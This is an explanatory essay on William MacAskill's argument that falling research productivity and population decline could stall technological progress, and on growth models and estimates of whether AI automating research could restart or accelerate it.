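# William MacAskill on technological stagnation and AGI as a way out of it

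## The slowdown in progress and the argument MacAskill builds on it

*What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is a defence of longtermism. MacAskill is one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, he defined longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". He argues that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can change the world those future people will live in. He therefore judges actions by their effects over thousands or even millions of years, and most of the book concerns events that could matter on that scale, such as extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the triumph of bad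 values. Chapter 7 considers the possibility that technological progress peters out without any disaster.

Stagnation here means a long period, possibly centuries, of near-zero technological progress. An economy whose growth falls from 2 percent a year to 1 has slowed down but is not stagnating. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including research. In the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that a world with AGI would not be stagnating. Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or one ruling group keeps control of the future indefinitely. He thinks AGI could make lock-in permanent, whereas without AGI he expects even a very rigid culture to change over many thousands of years.

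The usual proxy for technology is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists find its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is capital's share of national income, often about a third. Suppose output and capital each grow by 3 percent in a year and hours worked grow by 1 percent. Capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points of TFP growth. That remainder includes anything else that raises output. MacAskill quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that "technology" in this literature covers how well a country organises its markets as well as how good its machines are. A fall in TFP growth therefore does not by itself prove that invention has slowed.

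### The argument in six steps

1. **Ideas get harder to find.** People make the easy discoveries first. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time from a job at the patent office. Finding the Higgs boson, which MacAskill considers a minor advance by comparison, took the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that thousands of scientists and engineers spent a quarter of a century planning and building, for nearly $5 billion.
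2. **More researchers have made up for it.** The world has gained about seven billion people in two centuries, and a growing share of them have gone into research. The two trends have roughly cancelled out, which is why progress in the leading economies has been fairly steady.
3. **The number of researchers will stop growing.** Birth rates are falling, and the share of people who do research cannot pass 100 percent. The real ceiling is probably much lower.
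4. **So progress stalls, unless AGI or another source of researchers arrives.** The other source might be people whom poverty now keeps out of research, or larger families. AGI would be much bigger than either, because it would do the research itself.
5. **A stall is dangerous,** since humanity could spend centuries with the means to destroy itself and without the defences.
6. **AGI brings dangers of its own,** among them lock-in and the loss of human control to AI systems.

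As MacAskill understands the standard growth models, the world has about another century's worth of progress at present rates before progress levels off, which leaves time in which someone might automate research. He told 80,000 Hours that there was a "pretty good chance" of this happening. He also called stagnation a worry for people who expect AGI to take a long time. In the book he had put the chance of stagnation this century at 35 percent; in the interview he said one in three, and that this was probably a little high. By the time of a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he had become a researcher at Forethought, a centre for AI strategy, and was working mostly on AGI.

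### The evidence of a slowdown

MacAskill's main statistical evidence is TFP growth in the United States. He takes the data from the economist John Fernald and relies on an analysis by Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills. TFP growth has trended downward for about fifty years, which means that technology has kept improving, but generally by a smaller proportion each year. Growth rose temporarily during the information technology boom of the late 1990s.

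How dramatic the slowdown looks depends a good deal on the starting point. The newsletter Roots of Progress dates the peak of Western growth to around the first half of the twentieth century, so measuring from then shows a large drop. But MacAskill also cites an estimate that productivity in England grew by 18 percent a decade between 1810 and 1870, or about 1.7 percent a year, which he judges to be within a factor of two of American rates after the Second World War. He therefore finds that growth at the frontier has been roughly steady over two centuries, with perhaps a slight decline, a much milder change than the one measured from 1950.

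Alongside the statistics, MacAskill compares daily life at fifty-year intervals, drawing on Robert Gordon's history *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). A typical American in 1870 was probably a farmer who lit the house with candles and traveled by horse. By 1920, that person might have had electric light, a telephone and, with luck, a car. The next fifty years brought the refrigerator, central heating, the flush toilet, television and air travel. Between 1970 and 2020, the internet and the smartphone changed communication enormously and kitchens gained the microwave, but most other things in the house would be familiar to someone from 1970. MacAskill describes the changes outside information and communications as "pretty incremental".

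An obvious objection is that the statistics miss much of the internet's value. A Google search is free, for example, so it adds to GDP only through advertising. In endnote 7.10 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill replies that economists who have tried to correct for the missing value tend to find that it explains only a small part of the slowdown. He puts more weight on the point that mismeasurement can explain a fall in growth only if the statistics miss more now than they used to. If they missed half a percentage point of growth a year both before and after 1970, correcting them would raise growth in both periods but leave the drop between them unchanged. He thinks the older statistics probably missed more, given how much the telephone, radio, electric light and running water were worth to the people who first got them.

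Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the book in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, was unconvinced. He argues that many of the most talented people now write software, and that GDP captures little of what they produce. He guesses that many of the most productive people would rather give up half their salary than lose internet access, and that the internet has helped research more than the telephone did. He also expects a long lag between a discovery and its effect on GDP. MacAskill's logic is right, but it depends on comparing what the statistics missed before 1970 with what they have missed since. Neither quantity has been measured, and neither man estimates the earlier one. Lifland's point about lags is harder to dismiss, because a lag can cause a slump in the figures even if GDP is measured perfectly.

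MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was "sympathetic" to the idea that a great stagnation had already begun, but that his argument did not need it. His forecast would be the same if growth had held steady until today, because it is based on what happens once the supply of researchers stops growing. A slowdown since 1970 would be an early sign of the stagnation he forecasts.

### Earlier stalls

MacAskill also cites two historical periods when progress flourished and then faded. One is the Islamic Golden Age, whose beginning historians commonly link to the Abbasid Caliphate and its capital, Baghdad. Its scholars developed algebra and learned to break codes as well as make them. People had used ciphers since antiquity, but in the ninth century al-Kindi set out statistical methods for reading encrypted messages without the key.

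In his notes, MacAskill records that scholars disagree about when this progress slowed and by how much. The usual date is the twelfth century, but some revisionists hold that the slowdown came later or that there was hardly any. MacAskill claims only that a marked slowdown began at some point between 1200 and 1400. He cites Eric Chaney, who found that the proportion of Islamic books devoted to science fell during the medieval era, and Ahmet Kuru, who compares libraries and printing. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the biggest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the biggest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 copies of books and European presses a billion. Kuru's figures show a complete reversal, but they do not show when it happened, and part of the later gap reflects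 how fast Europe sped up.

The causes are also unclear. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes one hypothesis from the book, that an anti-scientific religious ideology spread because it helped political elites entrench their power. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill* interview, MacAskill described a similar idea, that politics changed in the tenth or eleventh century and ambitious thinkers found better rewards in theology than in science. That is a century or more before the slowdown he is willing to vouch for, perhaps because a scientific culture takes that long to decline.

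The other case is ancient Greece. Between about 800 and 300 BC, living standards improved, houses grew larger and sturdier, and philosophy flourished. Then Macedonia and later Rome took over the city states, and growth levelled off for centuries. The historian Ian Morris argues that income per person rose substantially during the boom. MacAskill accepts that there was growth but thinks Morris's estimates are "much too high".

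Both cases show that progress can stop, but they are much weaker evidence for MacAskill's mechanism. If the usual explanations are right, progress stopped because of conquest or a change in what society rewarded, and nobody suggests that Baghdad had run out of easy discoveries. Both stalls were also regional, and other societies carried on. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if only one society among thousands keeps growing, it eventually becomes the whole economy. A worldwide stall therefore needs a cause that works everywhere at once, such as an end to growth in the number of researchers worldwide.

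### Where Cowen comes in

The idea that the United States had already entered a long slowdown was familiar by 2022, largely because of Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *The great stagnation*, Cowen (2011) argued that Americans had used up their "low-hanging fruit", gains that came easily and could come only once, such as free land, immigrant labour and a run of powerful technologies. He argued that these had dwindled since the 1970s and that wages had stagnated. Apart from the "seemingly magical internet", he wrote in a passage that Roots of Progress quotes, material life was not so different from life in 1953.

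Cowen also counted schooling as low-hanging fruit, and it is his clearest example because a country can send most of its young people to school for the first time only once. Henderson (2011) gives Cowen's figures. In 1900, only 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated from high school. The share peaked at 80 percent in the late 1960s and then slipped to about 74 percent. A quarter of one percent of Americans went to college in 1900, compared with 40 percent when Cowen was writing.

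Henderson, who reviewed the book for Econlib (2011), complained that Cowen argued like a lawyer, piling up evidence for one side, some of it dubious. He found the point about education fairly persuasive but not the rest. His longer review on the Cato Institute site addressed a finding that Cowen had borrowed from the growth economist Charles Jones, that 80 percent of growth between 1950 and 1993 came from ideas already discovered, in a way that could not easily be repeated. Henderson replied that the future is unknowable, so Cowen might be right or wrong. He also thought the internet's huge unmeasured benefits were hard to reconcile with the word "stagnation".

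MacAskill uses the low-hanging fruit metaphor more narrowly, to refer to discoveries. The wheel can be invented only once, and whatever is left to invent tends to be harder. He leaves out land and immigration, and in place of schooling he discusses the limit on how large a share of the population can become researchers. Cowen predicts in his subtitle that America "will (eventually) feel better", while MacAskill fears that progress could stop worldwide for centuries.

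Cowen and MacAskill disagree more sharply about what growth is for. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen makes faster sustainable growth a central moral aim, with human rights as a constraint on pursuing it. This aim is appealing because growth compounds. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year for a thousand years ends up about 136 times larger than one that grows at 1.5 percent. Someone who cares about people in the distant future, as both men do, might conclude that nothing else matters nearly as much.

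MacAskill answers that nobody knows how to make growth faster for a thousand years. In the best models, the reforms that advocates of growth propose, such as making scientific institutions more efficient, would have a level effect, meaning they would make the economy larger without permanently raising its growth rate. So in *What We Owe the Future* he works with a rise from 1.5 to 2 percent that lasts a century, which he says would already be enormously difficult. In a hundred years, an economy grows 4.43-fold at 1.5 percent and 7.24-fold at 2 percent, so the faster economy ends up about 63 percent larger. After that both grow at 1.5 percent, and the gap stays at 63 percent. The reform has then moved the economy about 33 years ahead of where it would have been.

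Physical limits also make the gain from faster growth temporary. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, MacAskill argued to Cowen that growth must level off within 10,000 years. Growth of 2 percent a year for that long would multiply the world economy by roughly 10^86, but there are only about 10^67 atoms within 10,000 light years. Each atom would have to yield some 10^19 times what the whole world produces today. If there is a ceiling, the faster economy reaches it 33 years early and the slower one then catches up. Only the people who live in between are better off. Preventing extinction, or changing the values that guide the future, makes a difference for as long as there is a future.

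If growth has to end anyway, as this reply implies, technological progress will also stop sooner or later, so MacAskill's concern in the stagnation chapter has to be that it will stop too soon, while humanity is still vulnerable. He did raise a counterargument on Cowen's behalf, that growth might conceivably never level off and that even a small chance of this would have vast expected value, but he called it "super brittle" and set it aside.

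MacAskill described another defence of Cowen's position on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People such as Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison doubt that anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action, so they prefer to support things that have reliably done good in the past, such as growth. MacAskill disagrees, though he admits he has no conclusive argument. He says some things are predictable. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has held for decades, and people in effective altruism worried about pandemics well before Covid. But he also gave a good example in support of Cowen's view. John Stuart Mill and other early utilitarians wanted to save coal for future generations because they thought Britain would run out. They underestimated how much there was and did not foresee that innovation would provide substitutes. Mill's campaign for women's suffrage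 looks far better today, which MacAskill takes as a point in favour of working on values.

Cowen's own reply, in Conversations with Tyler, was that growth today builds better institutions, which reduce the risk of extinction. He said that countries with poor growth records lack the institutions to fight off a real threat to humanity. The 63 percent calculation does not apply to this argument, because the benefit no longer depends on the economy staying larger. A few decades of good government at the right moment might be enough. MacAskill called it a "different argument" and accepted part of it. He would focus less on growth itself, but at some margin he too would support innovation, democracy and trust because of their record over the past two hundred years.

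## Why each advance takes more researchers, and why they may run out

The main evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and two other economists. The paper compares how much growth a researcher produces now with how much one produced a few decades ago. It calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of technology by research effort. Effort means the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by researchers' wages. If a laboratory's budget doubles only because pay has doubled, its research effort has stayed the same.

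Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the density of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a growth rate of about 35 percent a year. As Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* recounts, they collected research spending from dozens of semiconductor firms and found that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year. American crop yields grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research devoted to raising them grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. The economists also found falling research productivity in medicine, where they compared gains in life expectancy with the research behind them, and at individual firms.

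For the United States as a whole, research effort has grown about 22-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. MacAskill extends the estimate back to 1800 in endnote 7.26 of *What We Owe the Future*. Since then, the population able to contribute to research at the frontier has grown at least 15-fold and the share of people doing research perhaps 30-fold, for a combined increase in research effort of about 450-fold. Extrapolating from historical research spending instead gives an increase of 1,000-fold. Because growth was roughly steady throughout, he concludes that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold. The early figures are rough, but even if he is too high by a factor of five, the fall would still be about 100-fold.

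The progress-studies essay *Draft for comment* describes two of the explanations for why each advance takes more researchers. A new invention is valuable only if it beats the best existing one, and that gets less likely as the best improves. Researchers also have more to learn before they reach the frontier, so they study for longer and specialise more narrowly, which makes it harder to connect distant fields.

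### The growth formula

Bloom and colleagues express all this in one equation:

growth rate of technology = α × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and S is research effort. α is a constant that sets the scale (unrelated to capital's share of income, which economists also call α). β measures how fast research productivity falls as technology improves. In economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, β was zero, so a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that this did not fit the twentieth century. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, without a proportional rise in growth.

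If β is above zero, steady growth needs a growing research workforce. For the growth rate to stay constant, S × A^(−β) has to stay constant. When technology grows at rate g, A^(−β) shrinks at rate β × g, so S must grow at β × g to make up for it. Rearranging gives:

steady growth of technology = growth of S ÷ β

Each doubling of technology also multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^β. The chip figures imply a β of only about 0.2, because effort grew by about 7 percent a year and density by 35 percent. Each doubling of density therefore took 14 percent more researchers than the last. Productivity fell so much in total because density doubled more than twenty times in 43 years. The same calculation for crops gives a β between 3 and 5.

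Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the whole economy, which means each doubling takes eight times the research effort. In endnote 7.24, MacAskill calls such numbers "somewhat aggressive" because better technology also makes it worthwhile to build more capital, and TFP leaves out that part of the gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner recalculated β for him using GDP per person, which grew by about 2 percent a year between 1950 and 2014 while research effort grew by about 4 percent. MacAskill uses the resulting β of 2 in the book, which means four times the effort per doubling. He admits that this figure could be too low, since GDP per person also rises for reasons unrelated to technology. It could also be too high if formal research and development has grown faster than research of all kinds.

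If the number of researchers stops growing and β is 2, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter, so the next doubling takes four times as long. Starting from today's growth of around 2 percent a year, the first doubling would take 75 years, the second 300 and the third 1,200. By the end of the second, technology would be growing by about an eighth of a percent a year. Progress would never stop completely, but growth this close to zero counts as stagnation.

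### Fewer people, fewer researchers

The number of researchers depends on the size of the population and the share of people who do research. That share can still rise. The United States spent 3.1 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2019, a figure MacAskill adjusts upwards because official statistics miss some of the cost of innovation. With a β of 2, a tenfold increase in the world's research effort could support technology about 3.2 times (√10) as advanced at the same growth rate, which equals about 58 years of 2 percent growth. This increase can happen only once, and much of it may have happened already. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner highlights an estimate that temporary changes of this kind account for 1.7 points of America's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s.

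The remaining factor is population, for which MacAskill relied on a 2020 projection by Stein Emil Vollset and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They expected the world's population to peak soon after mid-century and fall substantially by 2100, provided that women's education and access to contraceptives kept improving. At the time, the United Nations expected growth to continue until 2100, but MacAskill thought its demographers were underestimating the long-run fall in fertility.

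The UN has since moved towards his view. The United Nations (2024) projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable when few children die. The UN's figures were still current in July 2026, when Buchholz (2026) reported them in *Global population growth is slowing*. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, the population starts to decline in the early 2060s.

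A newer paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projects that the world's population will peak in 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026), a Chinese outlet, gives their peak as 9 billion people and adds that fertility is now falling fast in poor countries and among less educated people, who used to make up for low birth rates elsewhere. Population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations already born are still growing up and having children. It then declines unless fertility recovers.

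MacAskill writes that progress would be glacial if all new technology came from Switzerland. If the world's population shrank while problems got harder, he argues, "the entire world" would be in "the position of Switzerland".

MacAskill has some historical evidence that population matters. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut several regions off from one another. The economist Michael Kremer found that by 1500 the regions with more people had generally made more technological progress. Tasmania, with a small population, lost many of its complex tools, and the few people on nearby Flinders Island died out. MacAskill notes that the regions did not start out equal, since Mesopotamia already had agriculture. There are also only a handful of regions, so the comparison supports the link between population and progress but gives little indication of its strength.

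### Jones's shrinking world

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if population falls at a steady rate. In his model anyone may come up with ideas, so research effort falls along with population. In the simplest version, technology approaches a ceiling:

highest level ÷ today's level = (1 + β × g ÷ η)^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate and η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls. If β is 2, technology is now growing by 2 percent a year and the number of researchers is falling by 1 percent a year, the bracket comes to 1 + 2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 5. Technology would then never rise above √5, or about 2.2, times its present level, because the shrinking workforce would only ever do as much research as today's workforce would do in a century. After a hundred years, technology would be 1.9 times as advanced as now and growing by 0.2 percent a year.

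A population decline of 1 percent a year is plausible. If women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is nearly 30 percent smaller than the last, which is a decline of about 1 percent a year. In the UN data that Jones uses, the fertility rate was 1.6 in Germany and 1.4 in Japan. But the UN's main projection has world population barely falling before 2100, so it is more reasonable to assume a constant number of researchers for this century and a falling number after that.

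The table applies Jones's formula to several values of β, starting from 2 percent growth. Jones's own examples are gloomier because he starts from TFP growth of 1 percent, and income per person levels off at 60 to 90 percent above today's. He also shows that a shrinking population stops growth even when β is zero, so that ideas get no harder to find.

| β | Effort needed for each doubling | First and second doublings with a fixed number of researchers | Ceiling if researchers fall by 1 percent a year |
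|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 35 years, 35 years | 7.4 times today's level |
| 1 | 2 times | 50 years, 100 years | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 75 years, 300 years | 2.2 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 117 years, 933 years | 1.9 times |

Most arguments about β are therefore about when the stall comes. A β of zero would prevent it if the number of researchers held steady, but no value in the table would prevent it if that number kept falling.

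### Doubts about the measurements

In *Should-Read* (2017), the economist Brad DeLong responded to an early version of Bloom and colleagues' work by asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If researchers add the same amount to technology every year, that amount is a shrinking percentage of the total, so they look less productive even though they achieve as much as before. According to the blog Nintil, Bloom and colleagues concede that their title could have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

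In the formula, β is 1 when each researcher adds a constant amount. DeLong's question greatly changes the chip example, where β is 0.2 and each researcher in 2014 added over 100,000 times as much transistor density a year as one in 1971. It is much less reassuring about the economy as a whole, where β is 2 or 3 and each researcher adds less than before even in absolute terms. If β were 1 everywhere, the ceiling in a shrinking world would still rise only from 2.2 to 3.

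Alexey Guzey and his co-authors object to any use of TFP as a measure of research output. They have a point, because TFP can fall in a recession even though no knowledge has been lost. But the chip and crop results do not depend on TFP, and MacAskill's β of 2 comes from GDP per person, which has some of the same faults as TFP.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise a different problem with the data. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity, in farming and most other industries. But they object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's researchers, when research raises productivity over many years and knowledge also wears out. The delay matters less than it might seem, because if effort grows by a steady 4 percent a year, it was also growing by 4 percent twenty years ago, and the estimate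 of β is the same. The loss of knowledge matters more. Some of today's researchers may be replacing what has been lost, which would make new ideas look harder to find than they are. If the world's population shrinks, there could be too few researchers to replace the knowledge that wears out, and technology would then decline.

The most serious challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything that stops good ideas from raising output looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues tried to count the ideas directly. They linked American patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and tested four versions of the claim:

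- **Patents per research dollar** have risen since 1977. They fell only among firms listed on the stock market, and even there patents weighted by quality rose.
- **The response to extra research** has grown. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s it got 4.8 percent more.
- **Patenting after allowing for research spending** showed a clear long-run decline in only 2 of 18 statistical tests.
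- **The link between patents and growth** has not weakened. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster still increase their sales per worker faster.

Firms' growth from sources other than their own patents has declined, especially since 2002. Asterisk reports that in the 2025 version, patents per dollar were up about 50 percent since 1977, though with enough variation to leave the rise uncertain, and breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A breakthrough patent is worded differently from earlier patents but similarly to later ones, which suggests that others built on it. Asterisk attributes the slower growth to markets, where productive firms take business from weaker rivals less readily than they once did.

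This is good evidence against the simple story that researchers have run short of inventions since the 1970s. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ones could be more important and harder to find. The implications for β also depend on how much each patent adds to technology. If every patent adds the same amount, constant patents per dollar mean a β of 1. For β to be zero, patents per dollar would have to rise as fast as the whole stock of ideas, so a 50 percent rise in forty years suggests a β between 0 and 1. Growth would still fade with a fixed number of researchers, but more slowly. Markets that have worked badly since the 1970s also cannot explain a 500-fold fall since 1800. Repairing them might bring decades of faster growth, but it would not make up for a shortage of researchers.

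Fort and colleagues also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu which implies that β may be overestimated. As research employs a larger share of the workforce, it takes in people with less talent for it, so the average researcher achieves less even if ideas are no scarcer. That decline ends when the share stops rising. If this explains much of the 41-fold fall, a fixed research workforce would do better than MacAskill expects.

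### Schliesser's objections

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, accepts more of the data but doubts that anyone should base a forecast on it. He complains that MacAskill pays almost no attention to institutions. Better institutions raise α, the constant in the formula. A reform that doubled every researcher's output would raise the ceiling in Jones's shrinking-population scenario from 2.2 to 3 times today's technology. That is a large gain, but institutions would have to keep improving indefinitely to remove the ceiling.

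Schliesser also uses the Switzerland comparison against MacAskill and Jones, writing that neither really considers what would happen if a large part of the world had Swiss levels of education. This is unfair to Jones, who in another paper asks how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. MacAskill does not overlook such people either, and his endnotes allow a rough estimate of what they could add. He counts about 3.6 billion people in countries rich enough to contribute to frontier research. Including the rest of the world's 8.2 billion would multiply the potential workforce by 2.3, which with a β of 2 would sustain 2 percent growth for about 20 years. A tenfold rise in the share doing research would extend that to nearly 80 years. Schliesser is right that spreading education this widely would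 be worth doing, and it would delay stagnation, but the supply of untapped talent is finite.

Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats a model as a forecast. Jones himself wrote that his results "are not a forecast", and Schliesser argues that small errors in a growth model become large ones over centuries. Schliesser somewhat misidentifies the model, describing it as a version of the one that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published in 1956. In theirs, technology improves at a rate set outside the model, whereas Jones makes that rate depend on the number of researchers. The warning about errors still applies, because changing β from 3 to 1 cuts the time for the second doubling in the table from 933 years to 100. Any date for the stall is therefore unreliable. The prediction that growth fades is more reliable, as long as research effort stops growing and β stays above zero.

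Schliesser also says that a future leap in productivity need not have the same causes as the scientific and industrial revolutions. Such a leap would remove the stall, but he does not suggest what might cause it. Jones suggests some possible causes in a passage that Schliesser quotes. Medicine might reduce death rates to zero, so the population could grow even with few births. Groups with large families might come to make up most of humanity; Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Or AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising while the population falls. Large families would take generations to make up for falling birth rates elsewhere, but AI could add to research effort well before the population peaks.

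## How AGI could restart progress, and what could hold it back

In chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes two ways AGI could speed up growth, one of which he takes from the economist William Nordhaus. Human workers take about twenty years to raise, but AI workers can be manufactured, so an economy that relies on them can spend its output on making more. Suppose an AI worker, with the chips and machinery it needs, earns enough in two years to pay for another. The workforce and its output then double every two years, even if technology doesn't improve. If technology does improve, the payback time shrinks and growth speeds up. Nordhaus calls this a "supply-side singularity", because growth in his model accelerates without limit.

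Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled the other route, in which AI produces ideas. MacAskill's notes mention AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for fifty years. The Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan said it arrived decades before many people in the field expected. AI that produces ideas bears directly on stagnation, because the stall MacAskill describes comes from a shortage of researchers. Nordhaus's route could also supply researchers, since an economy that can build AI accountants can presumably build AI chemists.

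### More researchers, but no easier ideas

With AGI, research would no longer depend on the size of the human population, but ideas would still get harder to find. In the growth formula, research effort S would rise while β stayed the same. When β is 2, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technological growth of 2 percent, roughly the usual rate in the leading economies. If AI doubled research effort every year, technology would double every two years, a growth rate of about 35 percent.

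A one-time jump in research effort does much less than sustained growth. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times larger, and then the number of AI researchers stops growing. Technology grows by 20 percent a year at first, but each gain makes the next one harder, and after about 22 years growth is back at 2 percent and still falling. The world has made 58 years of progress in 22, but it still stagnates. AGI prevents stagnation only while the AI research workforce keeps growing.

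MacAskill expects the research effort from AI to grow very fast. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that human research effort rises by 4 or 5 percent a year. Improvements in how companies train AI models, and in how they refine them afterwards, each make the models about three times more efficient every year, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold. He argued that even if these trends slowed dramatically, AI would deliver at least a century's worth of progress in a decade. With a β of 2, progress that fast would require research effort to grow by about 40 percent a year, doubling every 21 months. The tenfold trend is far faster, but it depends on AI research, which also gets harder.

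### When AI improves AI

Imagine that an AI company hands all its research over to AI while its stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, which here means the quality of AI software, and the growth formula becomes:

growth rate of AI software = constant × A × A^(−β) = constant × A^(1−β)

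Progress accelerates if β for AI software is below 1 and fades if it is above 1. Below 1, each improvement adds researchers faster than it uses up the easy ideas. β for AI software could be much lower than the 2 or 3 estimated for the whole economy. β for chips was only about 0.2.

People who study this question usually quote r, the number of times software doubles when the total research behind it doubles. In the simple case r is 1/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. If researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, r is λ/β, where λ is below 1 to account for the duplication.

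In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work through examples in which the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. Even then, the software improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress.

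Acceleration is harder when the number of chips is fixed. If AI and robots can also build chips, factories and power stations, the AI workforce grows even when the software doesn't improve. With a β of 10, far worse than Bloom and colleagues found for the economy as a whole, an AI workforce that grows by 30 percent a year still raises technology by 3 percent a year. Better technology lets each factory build the next one sooner, so the workforce starts to grow by more than 30 percent and technology by more than 3. If no essential input stays fixed, growth accelerates at any finite β, and a high β only makes the acceleration start more slowly. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he finds this industrial version more likely than the software version. It would still reach physical limits eventually, though he thinks humanity could capture a thousand times more energy on Earth alone.

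Growth can accelerate even if some inputs stay fixed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond, who doubts that growth will explode, describes a calculation by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If doubling everything an automated economy can multiply raises output by only 68 percent of a doubling, because land and similar inputs stay fixed, the extra research makes up the missing 32 percent. This uses Bloom and colleagues' β of about 3. Above 68 percent, growth accelerates. The calculation assumes that the economy can get by with less land per unit of output, which may not hold for every scarce input.

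### Estimates for software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares these gains with the number of tests the developers ran and estimates r at 0.83, just below the threshold of 1. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each relies on a single average growth rate, and Epoch AI gives them less weight.

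In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because the company cannot add computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer move on to bigger machines, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Removing either upward adjustment would bring the result below 1. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

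Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models let a large enough number of weak researchers replace any brilliant one. They imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and also take over new tasks fast enough. If only the first happens, the tasks that still need humans slow progress. If only the second happens, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

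Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both need to be above 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about how fast AI becomes more efficient matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
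|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Chess engine |
| Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Computer vision |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | Several kinds of software, with adjustments |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Efficiency of AI models |

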